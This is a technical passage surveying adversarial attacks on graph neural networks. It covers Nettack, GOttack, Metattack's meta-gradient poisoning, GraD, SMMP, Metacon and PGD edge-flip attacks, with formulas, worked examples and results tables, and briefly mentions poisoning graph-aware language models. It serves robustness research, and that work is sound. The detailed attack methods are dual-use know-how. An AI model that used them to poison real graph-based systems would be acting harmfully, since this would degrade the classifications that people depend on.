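Zügner and colleagues used three graphs: Cora-ML, Citeseer, and Polblogs, the network of political blogs. They kept only the largest connected part of each. They labeled 20 percent of the nodes, using half of these to train the surrogate and half to decide when to stop training, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

For each split, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten had the highest margins, ten had the lowest, and the other 20 were chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this choice may underrepresent nodes with many links. The budget was the target's number of links plus two. After each attack, Zügner and colleagues trained the victim on the changed graph and, according to their slides, repeated the training ten times.

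The table gives the percentage of targets that each victim model still classified correctly. The gradient baseline and the random insertion of edges between classes were direct attacks that changed only edges.

| Graph | Victim | No attack | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random inter-class | Nettack, influencer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 84 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
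| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 76 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 71 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| Polblogs | Column Network | 92 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| Polblogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

Before the attack, the surrogate classified every target on Cora-ML correctly, and the GCN classified 90 percent correctly. Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy on these targets to 1 percent. The surrogate has no nonlinearity and uses weights trained on the clean graph, so this is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to model the nonlinearity or how the attack changes the weights when the victim is an undefended GCN.

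Nettack could also change words, so that 1 percent isn't purely the result of edge flips. In tests on the surrogate, changing only links raised the loss more than changing only words, but doing both worked best and needed about three changes for a misclassification. Nettack therefore had an advantage over the gradient baseline on Cora-ML and Citeseer when the victim was a GCN or a Column Network. The comparison is fairer on Polblogs, which has no features to change, and against DeepWalk, which ignores features and for which Zügner and colleagues restricted Nettack to links. Nettack was still the stronger attack in both cases. On Polblogs, the GCN classified 6 percent of the targets correctly after Nettack and 41 percent after the gradient attack. The gradient attack was slightly less effective than adding random edges to the other class, which left 36 percent correct.

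The other victims are quite different from the surrogate. A Column Network is another supervised model that combines each node's features with information from its neighbors. DeepWalk takes many random walks through the graph and learns a vector for each node from the nodes that appear near it on those walks. A separate classifier then predicts the node's class from its vector. Zügner and colleagues did not design Nettack for either model, but after the attack DeepWalk classified at most 2 percent of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and Citeseer. The attack transferred less well to the Column Network, which still classified 47 percent of the targets correctly on Polblogs.

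Influencer attacks did much less damage. On all three graphs, randomly linking the target to nodes of other classes reduced the GCN's accuracy more than carefully chosen flips at the target's neighbors. The gap was widest on Polblogs, where 86 percent of the targets were still classified correctly after the influencer attack. Nodes there average about 27 links, so one distorted neighbor has little effect. The last entry for DeepWalk looks like an error, since it would mean the influencer attack raised accuracy from 63 to 91 percent.

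Zügner and colleagues also divided the targets by their number of links.

| Links of the target | Correct before (%) | Correct after Nettack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 87.8 | 0.3 |
| 6–10 | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| 11–20 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 21–100 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Over 100 | 100 | 5.0 |

The budget grows with the number of links, so an attacker could make 102 changes when targeting a node with 100 links. When Chen and colleagues fixed the limit at 20 changes, they found the best-connected nodes much harder to attack. On the 40 Polblogs nodes with the most links, Nettack succeeded against a GCN 10 percent of the time, while direct FGA succeeded 45 percent of the time.

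### Attacking with part of the graph

All of these attacks used the whole graph. To test how much of it Nettack needs, Zügner and colleagues ran the attack on only a subgraph around the target. They built the subgraph by adding the target's neighbors, then the neighbors of those nodes, and so on up to a chosen size. They trained Nettack's surrogate on this subgraph and used Nettack to choose changes within it. They then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

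A direct attack still did significant damage with 10 percent of the graph visible, although it needed fewer changes when the whole graph was visible. The influencer attack needed more changes, and about 75 percent of the graph had to be visible.

The direct result is less surprising given how Nettack scores a flip. The subgraph starts with the target's neighborhood, which supplies most of the weights in the target's row of Â². The attacker mainly loses the choice of distant partners and some of the data for training the surrogate. An attacker who saw a random 10 percent of the nodes would be in a worse position, because many of the target's neighbors would be missing.

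### Narrowing the candidates by position

Nettack scores every possible partner for the target, even though most have no chance of being the best. If the good partners had something in common, an attack could skip the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), an extended version of the Nettack study, looks for such patterns in the attack's choices, mainly as a first step towards detecting attacks. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses a pattern to speed up the attack.

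GOttack classifies each node by the positions, called orbits, that it occupies in connected subgraphs of up to five nodes. For example, the two ends of a five-node chain share one orbit, and the middle node has another. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each of the 73 orbits and groups nodes by their two most frequent ones. It then considers only links between the target and nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, which lie at the outer ends of elongated subgraphs. This cuts the candidates to about 23 percent of all nodes. Among these links, it picks the flip that gives the highest surrogate loss, as Nettack does. GOttack counts orbits once per graph, which takes 0.17 seconds on Cora.

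Alom and colleagues argue that nodes on the periphery of a graph are far from most targets, and that under homophily distant nodes tend to have different labels. They also report that Nettack selects peripheral nodes more often than others, although how much more often varies a lot between graphs.

| Graph | Nodes in the group (%) | Nettack's first flips that used the group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
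| Cora | 24.0 | 77.0 |
| Citeseer | 22.0 | 51.6 |
| Polblogs | 9.4 | 97.5 |
| Pubmed | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The pattern is strong on the first three graphs. On Pubmed, Nettack chose the group only slightly more often than expected from its size, and on BlogCatalog, a social network with a homophily ratio of 0.40, it did so slightly less often than expected. Distance may not fully explain the pattern, because nodes at the ends of chains usually have few links, and a GCN gives more weight to neighbors with few links wherever they are.

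Alom and colleagues tested the attack with one flip per target, five graphs and three victim models. They report an overall misclassification rate of 52.08 percent for GOttack and 47.02 percent for Nettack, the second best. These figures match the medians of the 15 graph-model results. The means are much closer, at 45.9 and 44.8 percent, and both are below SGA's mean of 46.3 percent. SGA is an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target.

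The time saved also depends on the graph. GOttack took 512 seconds on BlogCatalog against 917 for Nettack, and 48 against 60 on Cora, but on Pubmed it was 3 seconds slower. FGA was faster than both on BlogCatalog, at 223 seconds. GOttack's advantage over Nettack is therefore mostly speed, and it is faster only on some graphs. In the 2026 comparison by Ngo and colleagues, whose team includes both of GOttack's lead authors, each attack flipped one edge per Cora target, and the model was then retrained. The misclassification rates were 33.5 percent for Nettack, 33.3 for GOttack and 30.0 for FGA.

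## Lowering accuracy across the whole graph by poisoning

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all the test nodes could run Nettack on one node after another. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tried a version of this, using Nettack to choose each edge flip for a new, randomly selected node. It did some damage on Citeseer, but on Cora-ML and Polblogs it didn't finish within three days. Nettack also keeps its surrogate's weights fixed, so it can't be used to search for flips that do their damage by changing the weights the victim learns. Such flips can cause errors even at nodes far from any changed edge, and Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to find them.

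### A training run inside the attacker's problem

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks a graph, the victim trains on it, and only then can the attacker measure the damage. Written out, the problem is

choose A′ to maximize ℓ_atk(f_θ*(A′, X)), where θ* minimizes ℓ_train(f_θ(A′, X)),

subject to the budget of Δ flips. This is called a bilevel problem, because one optimization sits inside the other. Scoring a single candidate graph exactly takes a complete training run.

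There are far too many possible sets of edge flips to try them all. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5 percent of the edges allows 399 flips among about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. The number of possible sets of 399 flips has 1,766 digits.

### Differentiating through training

Metattack treats the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that stays fixed while the model trains. Meta-learning researchers already improved hyperparameters by computing how a small change in each one would affect the loss at the end of training. Metattack computes this effect for every entry of A, but uses it to find changes that increase that loss.

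The surrogate is the same two-layer linear GCN that Nettack uses. Starting from random weights θ₀, it trains by gradient descent with learning rate α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ ℓ_train(f_θₜ(A, X)).

After T steps, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the graph, called the meta-gradient, is

g = ∇_f ℓ_atk · [∇_A f_θ_T + ∇_θ f_θ_T · ∇_A θ_T], with ∇_A θₜ₊₁ = ∇_A θₜ − α ∇_A ∇_θ ℓ_train(f_θₜ(A, X)).

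The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of an edge on the final predictions when the weights are fixed. The second is the edge's effect through the weights, which the formula on the right accumulates one training step at a time.

A single entry Aᵤᵥ has no influence on the initial weights θ₀, which are random. In the first training step, the model averages over neighbors, compares its predictions for the labeled nodes with their labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If a slightly larger Aᵤᵥ would change that adjustment, then θ₁ depends on Aᵤᵥ, and the attack records how much. In the second step, Aᵤᵥ affects the adjustment both through the averages and through the weights left by the first step. Following this dependence through all T steps is called unrolling the training.

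For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and scores a node by multiplying w by the average of the node's value and its neighbors' values. A positive score means class 1. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step, with a logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, on a labeled class-1 paper that has the value +1 and no links. The paper's average is +1, and the step sets w to half of that, 0.5. An unlabeled class-1 paper elsewhere in the graph, also with the value +1 and no links, then scores +0.5 and is classified correctly.

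Now the attacker links the labeled paper to one with the value −3. The labeled paper's average becomes −1, so the training step sets w to −0.5. The unlabeled paper now scores −0.5 and gets the wrong class, although nothing near it has changed. If the new edge has weight a, the labeled paper's average is (1 − 3a)/(1 + a), which initially falls at a rate of 4 as a increases from 0. The trained weight and the unlabeled paper's score therefore fall at a rate of 2. An ordinary gradient, with w fixed at 0.5, would be zero because the unlabeled paper has no connection to the new edge.

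### Which errors to maximize

The attacker wants to maximize the error on the unlabeled nodes but doesn't know their labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for this error. One, Meta-Train, maximizes the training loss on the labeled nodes, since a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. But a model can also fit its training nodes well and still fail elsewhere. In the example, the labeled paper scores +0.5 both before and after the attack, so its loss doesn't change, even though the unlabeled paper is misclassified after the attack.

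Meta-Self first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the unlabeled nodes. It then maximizes the loss on those nodes. Some of the predicted labels are wrong (a GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph misclassifies about one node in six). The attack uses them only to compute this loss, and the surrogate still trains on the true labels of the labeled nodes.

The full procedure for Meta-Self is:

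1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to label the unlabeled nodes.
2. Reset the weights to random values and train for T steps on the current graph. The main experiments used T = 100.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabeled nodes and its meta-gradient gᵤᵥ for every pair of nodes.
4. Score each pair by S(u, v) = gᵤᵥ(1 − 2Aᵤᵥ). This leaves the sign unchanged for a missing edge and reverses it for an existing one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry.
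5. Flip the pair with the highest score, unless this would leave a node without links or noticeably alter the distribution of link counts. In that case, take the next best pair.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The attack takes 399 rounds and about 40,000 training steps on Cora-ML when the number of flips is 5 percent of the number of edges. It is greedy like Nettack, and it can misjudge the effect of a whole flip, as FGA can.

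### Cheaper approximations

Computing the exact meta-gradient requires second derivatives and storing the weights from every training step in memory. Zügner and Günnemann tested two ways to avoid this. The simpler one, called first-order, trains the surrogate, treats its final weights as constants, and takes the ordinary gradient with respect to A. This drops the term for an edge's effect on the weights, so it would miss the harmful edge in the one-weight example.

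The other approximation adds up ordinary gradients from the whole course of training:

g ≈ Σₜ [λ ∇_A ℓ_train(f_θₜ) + (1 − λ) ∇_A ℓ_self(f_θₜ)],

where ℓ_self is the loss on the self-assigned labels and λ sets the balance between the two losses. At each step, the attack treats the current weights as constants, so it ignores how an edge that alters one step also alters the later ones. But the sum favors edges that raise the loss throughout training. With λ = 1, it would notice the harmful edge in the example, because linking the labeled paper to the one with the value −3 raises the training loss while w stays at 0.5.

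### The effect of changing 5 percent of the edges

Zügner and Günnemann labeled 10 percent of the nodes and ran each attack on five random splits. They trained every victim ten times on each altered graph. The table gives the percentage of unlabeled nodes that the victim misclassified after the attacker changed 5 percent of the edges. DICE is a baseline that flips a coin for each change, then either deletes a random edge within a class or adds a random edge between classes. It uses the true labels of all nodes, which the other attacks in the table don't have. "Summed" is the second approximation with λ = 1.

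| Graph | Victim | No attack | DICE | First-order | Summed | Meta-Train | Meta-Self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Cora-ML | Column Network | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| Citeseer | Column Network | 28.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
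| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.0 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| Polblogs | Column Network | 7.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| Polblogs | DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 14.5 | 59.0 |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error by 7.9 points. With about 2,530 unlabeled nodes, its 399 edge flips caused roughly 200 extra errors, compared with about 35 for DICE. The first-order attack had almost no effect and was weaker than DICE in most comparisons. It leaves out only the effect of edges on the weights, so that effect must account for most of Metattack's strength. The summed gradients recover much of that strength on the two citation networks when the victim is a GCN or a Column Network.

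The attacks transferred inconsistently to DeepWalk. On Polblogs, Meta-Self raised DeepWalk's error to 59 percent, which is worse than random guessing between two classes. On Citeseer, Meta-Self had no effect on DeepWalk, while DICE raised its error to 39.1 percent and the Nettack baseline to 41.2 percent. Against the GCN on Citeseer, Meta-Self was more effective than the Nettack baseline, with an error of 34.6 percent compared with 31.9 percent.

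Self-assigned labels gave the stronger attack on the GCN at this budget, but when the attacker changed 10 percent of the edges on Cora-ML, Meta-Train reached 37.3 percent and Meta-Self 34.5 percent. Knowing the true labels of the unlabeled nodes didn't reliably help. At the 5 percent budget, the attack with those labels reached only 21.0 percent against the GCN on Cora-ML, although on Polblogs it reached 25.6 percent, higher than Meta-Self.

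Small budgets had very little effect on the citation networks. Changing 1 percent of the edges on Cora-ML, about 80 flips, raised the GCN's error only from 16.6 to 17.0 percent. Unrolling fewer training steps did not always weaken the attack. With 10 steps, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7 percent, more than with the full 100, but only to 29.9 percent on Citeseer and 17.4 percent on Polblogs.

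After Meta-Self changed 5 percent of the edges in Citeseer, the GCN and the Column Network were both less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the words in each paper and ignored the links. This result is easier to get on Citeseer than on Cora, because Citeseer's links help less even before the attack.

Metattack requires knowledge of much more of the graph than a direct Nettack attack. Zügner and Günnemann also ran it on a subgraph with 30 percent of the nodes, built outward from the labeled ones, and copied the flips into the full graph. With a 10 percent budget of edge flips, this raised the GCN's error to 21.2 percent on Cora-ML and 28.7 percent on Citeseer, compared with 34.5 and 38.6 percent when the attacker had the whole graph. The Citeseer error was barely above the clean error of 28.5 percent, so the subgraph attack worked against the GCN only on Cora-ML.

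### Damage to the weights

A poisoned graph can cause errors by making the victim model learn bad weights and by distorting the averages the model computes when it makes predictions. To separate the two effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25 percent of the edges changed. They then used each set of weights on both graphs.

| Weights learned on | Accuracy on the clean graph (%) | Accuracy on the poisoned graph (%) |
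| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean graph | 85 | 83 |
| Poisoned graph | 52 | 49 |

The attack does nearly all its damage through the model's weights. Weights trained on the clean graph lose only two points of accuracy when a quarter of the graph's edges are changed, so the same flips would make a very poor evasion attack. Weights trained on the poisoned graph stay bad even on the clean graph, so a defender who discovers the attack has to retrain the model as well as restore the original edges. A direct attack on a single node works differently, by distorting the average over the target's own neighbors.

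### The edges Metattack changes

Zügner and Günnemann counted Meta-Self's flips on Cora-ML by whether the two nodes had the same label.

| Flip | Same label (% of flips) | Different labels (% of flips) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Deletion | 15.3 | 3.9 |

About four-fifths of the flips were additions, and most of those were inter-class edges. More than a quarter of all flips were not inter-class additions, although Liu and colleagues describe Metattack as using almost its whole budget on such additions. The 13.3 percent of flips that added edges within a class or removed edges between classes made the graph slightly more homophilous.

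Connecting nodes of different classes can't fully explain the damage, because DICE makes only flips that reduce homophily and does far less harm than Metattack. The comparison slightly disadvantages DICE, which uses about half its budget on deletions, while Metattack uses only a fifth. Even so, the choice of which inter-class edges to add clearly matters a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann found only a slight preference for nodes with few links and for pairs that were far apart, and they left open what makes the chosen edges so destructive.

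### Flips wasted on nodes that are already wrong

Later attacks keep Metattack's greedy loop and change the loss or the surrogate. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, argue that the usual cross-entropy loss wastes flips. If p is the surrogate's probability for a node's assigned class, the node's loss is −log p, and its gradient is

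−(1/p) · ∂p/∂A.

The gradient is therefore multiplied by 10 for a node with p = 0.1, but only by 2.5 for a node with p = 0.4. The surrogate has probably already misclassified the node with p = 0.1, but the attack keeps using edge flips on it. GraD maximizes −p instead, which removes the factor 1/p.

With two classes, GraD favors nodes near the decision boundary, although its paper describes it as giving all nodes equal importance. If p is the predicted probability of a node's true class, ∂p/∂A equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the node's score. For a node with p = 0.2, which is already misclassified, and one with p = 0.6, which is still classified correctly, cross-entropy weights the score gradients by 0.8 and 0.4, so it favors the first. GraD weights them by 0.16 and 0.24, so it favors the second, where another edge flip might cause a new error.

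### A surrogate that keeps differences between nodes

Liu and colleagues changed the surrogate instead, because a GCN's averaging removes some of the differences between nodes that the attacker wants to exploit, and the gradient then doesn't reflect them. Their proof that these differences shrink applies only after enough rounds of averaging. The usual surrogate has just two, so their argument depends mainly on their experiments.

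Their surrogate with multi-level propagation, SMMP, passes several versions of the features through each layer side by side:

H_l = σ([H_{l−1}, Ĥ¹, …, Ĥᴷ] W), with Ĥᵏ = (ÂᵏH_{l−1}, BN(ÂᵏH_{l−1})).

Here H_{l−1} is the layer's input before averaging, and ÂᵏH_{l−1} is the same input after k rounds of averaging. BN is batch normalization, which rescales each feature across the nodes and so spreads their values out again. The brackets denote concatenation of these versions, which the trainable matrix W then combines. The averaged versions let the surrogate imitate a GCN, and the unaveraged input preserves the differences between nodes.

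Liu and colleagues labeled 10 percent of the nodes and changed 5 percent of the edges. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. AtkSE, another variant of Metattack, uses slightly modified copies of the graph to make the meta-gradient more stable.

| Attack | Cora (%) | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 |
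| DICE | 80.9 | 82.5 | 69.0 |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 |
| SMMP | 68.7 | 68.2 | 55.7 |

On Cora-ML, SMMP lowered the GCN's accuracy by 15.8 points, about twice as much as Metattack. SMMP also appears to use GraD's loss, so the difference between the last two rows is probably due mostly to the surrogate. That difference is large on Cora-ML, moderate on Cora and negligible on Citeseer. SMMP beat the best earlier attack by 0.7 to 6.5 points against two other GNNs, GAT and GraphSAGE.

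### Edges around labeled nodes

Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* that attacks based on meta-gradients rarely flip an edge between two unlabeled nodes. They changed 5 percent of the edges on Citeseer, with 10 percent of the nodes labeled, and counted how many flips involved zero, one or two labeled nodes. PGD optimizes many edges together and doesn't use meta-gradients.

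| Attack | Both labeled | One labeled | Neither labeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Metattack joined two unlabeled nodes in an average of only 0.5 of the 183 flips, compared with about 148 if the attacker had picked pairs at random.

Yoon and colleagues trace the pattern to the term for the weights, ∇_A θ_T. The surrogate trains only on labeled nodes, so an edge can change its weights only by changing the predictions for those nodes. An edge at a labeled node does this directly, while an edge between two unlabeled nodes has at most a weaker effect, and none if it is too far from every labeled node. They measured the two parts of the meta-gradient and found that the direct effect on predictions was about the same for all three kinds of pair, but the effect through training was much larger for pairs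 with a labeled node. Labeling more nodes spread the flips more evenly.

Metattack's tendency to flip edges around labeled nodes has been called a bias, but it is also part of why the attack works. Metattack does almost all of its damage by changing the weights the model learns, and edges around labeled nodes affect those weights most. Yoon and colleagues tested an attack that kept the surrogate's weights fixed, so it did not account for how flips affect training. It made more flips between unlabeled nodes but did less damage than Metattack.

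Their own attack, Metacon, keeps the unrolled training but gives the unlabeled nodes a part in it. It makes a second copy of the graph with some changes, such as randomly dropped edges, and adds a contrastive loss to the surrogate's training loss:

ℓ_sur = ℓ_train + λ Σᵤ ℓ_con(u), summed over the unlabeled nodes u.

For each of these nodes, let pᵤ be the surrogate's class probabilities on the original graph and p̂ᵤ those on the copy. With s as cosine similarity,

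ℓ_con(u) = −log [e^{s(pᵤ, p̂ᵤ)} / (e^{s(pᵤ, p̂ᵤ)} + Σ_{k≠u} (e^{s(pᵤ, p̂ₖ)} + e^{s(p̂ᵤ, p̂ₖ)}))].

The loss is low when the surrogate makes similar predictions for the same node in both graphs and different predictions for different nodes. It needs no labels, so edges between unlabeled nodes can now affect training. Metacon-S uses this loss, which compares every pair of nodes. Metacon-D uses a loss that avoids the pairwise comparisons and needs fewer resources. On Cora, Metattack needed 5.5 GB of memory, Metacon-D 6.3 GB and Metacon-S 22.4 GB.

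Yoon and colleagues report the following accuracies for a GCN trained after 5 percent of the edges had changed.

| Attack | Cora (%) | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) | Polblogs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 95.0 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| AtkSE | 79.5 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| GraD | 76.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 75.1 |
| Metacon-S | 75.4 | 76.0 | 64.1 | 75.1 |
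| Metacon-D | 75.3 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 |

Metacon-D beat Metattack by 0.7 to 2.0 points, which is small given that the standard deviations over five runs are mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon's settings but ran the other attacks with their published ones. Including the unlabeled nodes isn't always enough to improve on Metattack. When the extra loss trained the surrogate to predict links instead, the attack was weaker than Metattack on Citeseer, leaving the GCN with 70.2 percent accuracy.

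The two sets of results also disagree about the earlier attacks. Liu and colleagues, whose team includes the developers of AtkSE and GraD, found that both attacks beat Metattack on all three graphs. Yoon and colleagues found that AtkSE was weaker than Metattack on all four of their graphs, and that GraD was better by more than half a point only on Polblogs. They did not test SMMP, so its much larger advantage has not been checked in the same way.

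### Beyond the greedy loop

Metattack never undoes an edge flip. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* introduced Meta-PGD, which uses the same meta-gradients but adjusts many fractional edge changes together, so it can revise its earlier choices. The paper reports that Meta-PGD is often stronger than Metattack, and that attacks that unroll training almost always do more damage than reusing the flips from an evasion attack. Training Metattack's surrogate with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, can weaken the attack compared with plain stochastic gradient descent.

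EvA (Akhondzadeh et al., 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients to search for sets of edge flips. It lowered accuracy by about 11 percent more on average than the best earlier attack, but only in the evasion setting, where it can score each candidate set by running a fixed model once. A poisoning version would have to train a new model for each candidate.

Newer studies of poisoning still rely on the older setup. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its defense against gray-box global poisoning, which it calls the commonly used scenario. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses graphs altered by Nettack and Metattack to poison language models that take graphs as input. It retrains only the component that converts the graph into a form the language model can read, so the poisoned edges enter the system through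 that component.

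## Optimizing many edges at once and attacking large graphs

Nettack and Metattack choose one edge flip at a time and never undo one. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen et al., 2019) proposed an attack that assigns a number to every possible flip, adjusts all the numbers together, and chooses which edges to flip only at the end. Storing a number for every pair of nodes is manageable on Cora but not on a graph with millions of nodes, so attacks on larger graphs search only some of the pairs.

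### Partial flips

Xu and colleagues give each possible flip a strength s between 0 and 1. With a strength of 0.3, a missing edge enters the GCN's averages with a weight of 0.3, and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7:

A′ᵤᵥ = Aᵤᵥ + (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ) sᵤᵥ.

The attacker's loss ℓ now changes smoothly with the strengths, so the attacker can increase it by gradient steps. The strengths may add up to at most Δ, the budget. Each round takes a gradient step of size η and then brings the result back within the budget:

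a = s + η ∇ℓ(s), then s_new = clip(a − μ).

Here "clip" raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. If the clipped entries of a already add up to Δ or less, μ is 0. Otherwise, μ is the positive number that makes the total exactly Δ. This second step is a projection: it finds the allowed strengths closest to a, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack finds μ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Narrowing an interval from width 2 to 0.00001 takes 18 halvings.

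As an example, take three possible flips and a budget of two. Flip 1 raises the loss by 0.5, flips 2 and 3 raise it by 0.4 each, and making both 2 and 3 adds another 0.6. This could happen if neither flip is enough to change a node's class without the other. The relaxed loss is

ℓ = 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.4s₃ + 0.6s₂s₃.

A greedy attack picks flip 1, then flip 2 or 3, and ends with a loss of 0.9. PGD starts with all strengths at 0 and, with η = 1, first moves to (0.50, 0.40, 0.40), which is within the budget. The gradient there is (0.50, 0.64, 0.64), because flips 2 and 3 now increase each other's effect on the loss. The next step gives a = (1.00, 1.04, 1.04), which is over the budget, so PGD subtracts μ = 0.36 from each strength to bring the total back to 2.

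| Round | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

PGD ends with flips 2 and 3 and a loss of 1.4. Flip 1 looked best at the start, but the projection subtracts the same amount from every flip's strength, so a flip with a below-average gradient gradually loses its share of the budget.

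### What rounding loses

The strengths in this example happen to end as whole numbers. If flip 1 raises the loss by 0.9 instead of 0.5, PGD settles at (1, 0.5, 0.5), where the relaxed loss is 1.45. An edge must be either present or absent, so the attacker has to round. Xu and colleagues treat each strength as the probability of making that flip, draw 20 random graphs, discard those over budget, and keep the most damaging of the rest. The best pair is still 2 and 3, with a loss of 1.4, but sampling can't produce it because every draw includes flip 1. Adding both of the other flips would exceed the budget, so the best possible result is flip 1 with one of them, for a loss of 1.3.

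Rounding can therefore produce a lower loss than the relaxed solution and miss the best set of whole flips. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, by Geisler and colleagues, recommends monitoring this error. It also adds the Δ flips with the highest strengths as one non-random candidate alongside the random draws, which guarantees at least one graph within the budget.

FGA can misestimate the effect of fully flipping an edge because it extrapolates from the gradient at the current graph. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) raises this objection to gradient attacks on edges in general. The objection applies less to PGD, which recomputes the gradient as the flip strengths pass through intermediate values.

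Xu and colleagues tested PGD on a GCN with fixed weights, using 140 labeled nodes on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes the GCN misclassified after the attacker changed 5 percent of the edges. The greedy attack is Meta-Self without the retraining, so it also assumes fixed weights. The Carlini-Wagner loss comes from attacks on image classifiers and gives the attacker no further gain once a node is misclassified.

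| Attack | Cora (%) | Citeseer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 27.8 | 37.1 |

Joint search with a cross-entropy loss added 2.8 points to the error on Cora and 1.4 on Citeseer, but this advantage depends on the loss.

### Spending the budget on nodes that can still change

GraD's developers argued that cross-entropy wastes flips on misclassified nodes in poisoning attacks. Geisler and colleagues had already found the same problem in attacks on models with fixed weights. In some of their attacks on a one-layer GCN, accuracy fell in the first rounds and then recovered almost to its original level, while the cross-entropy loss kept rising. The waste is worst when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes, because there are then enough misclassified nodes to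 absorb every flip.

They show that, when the model's weights are fixed, the attacker can maximize the number of errors by ignoring nodes that are already misclassified and attacking the others in order of margin, smallest first. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes don't affect one another and that the number of edge flips a node needs depends only on its margin. The second assumption is rough, because well-connected nodes usually need more flips. But the rule is still useful for judging a loss, and they propose two losses that roughly follow it.

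Masked cross-entropy (MCE) averages the usual loss over only the nodes that are still correct. The tanh margin is

tanh(max_{c≠y} z_c − z_y),

where z_c is the model's score for class c before softmax and y is the correct class. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so the loss barely changes for nodes far from the decision boundary on either side.

The next table shows how strongly each loss rewards a small reduction in a node's margin when there are two classes. The margin here is the difference between the scores before softmax.

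| Margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | MCE | Tanh margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 (barely wrong) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 (barely right) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the highest reward for the node that is already misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives no reward for that node but treats the two correctly classified nodes alike, so an attacker may use many edge flips on a confident prediction without changing it.

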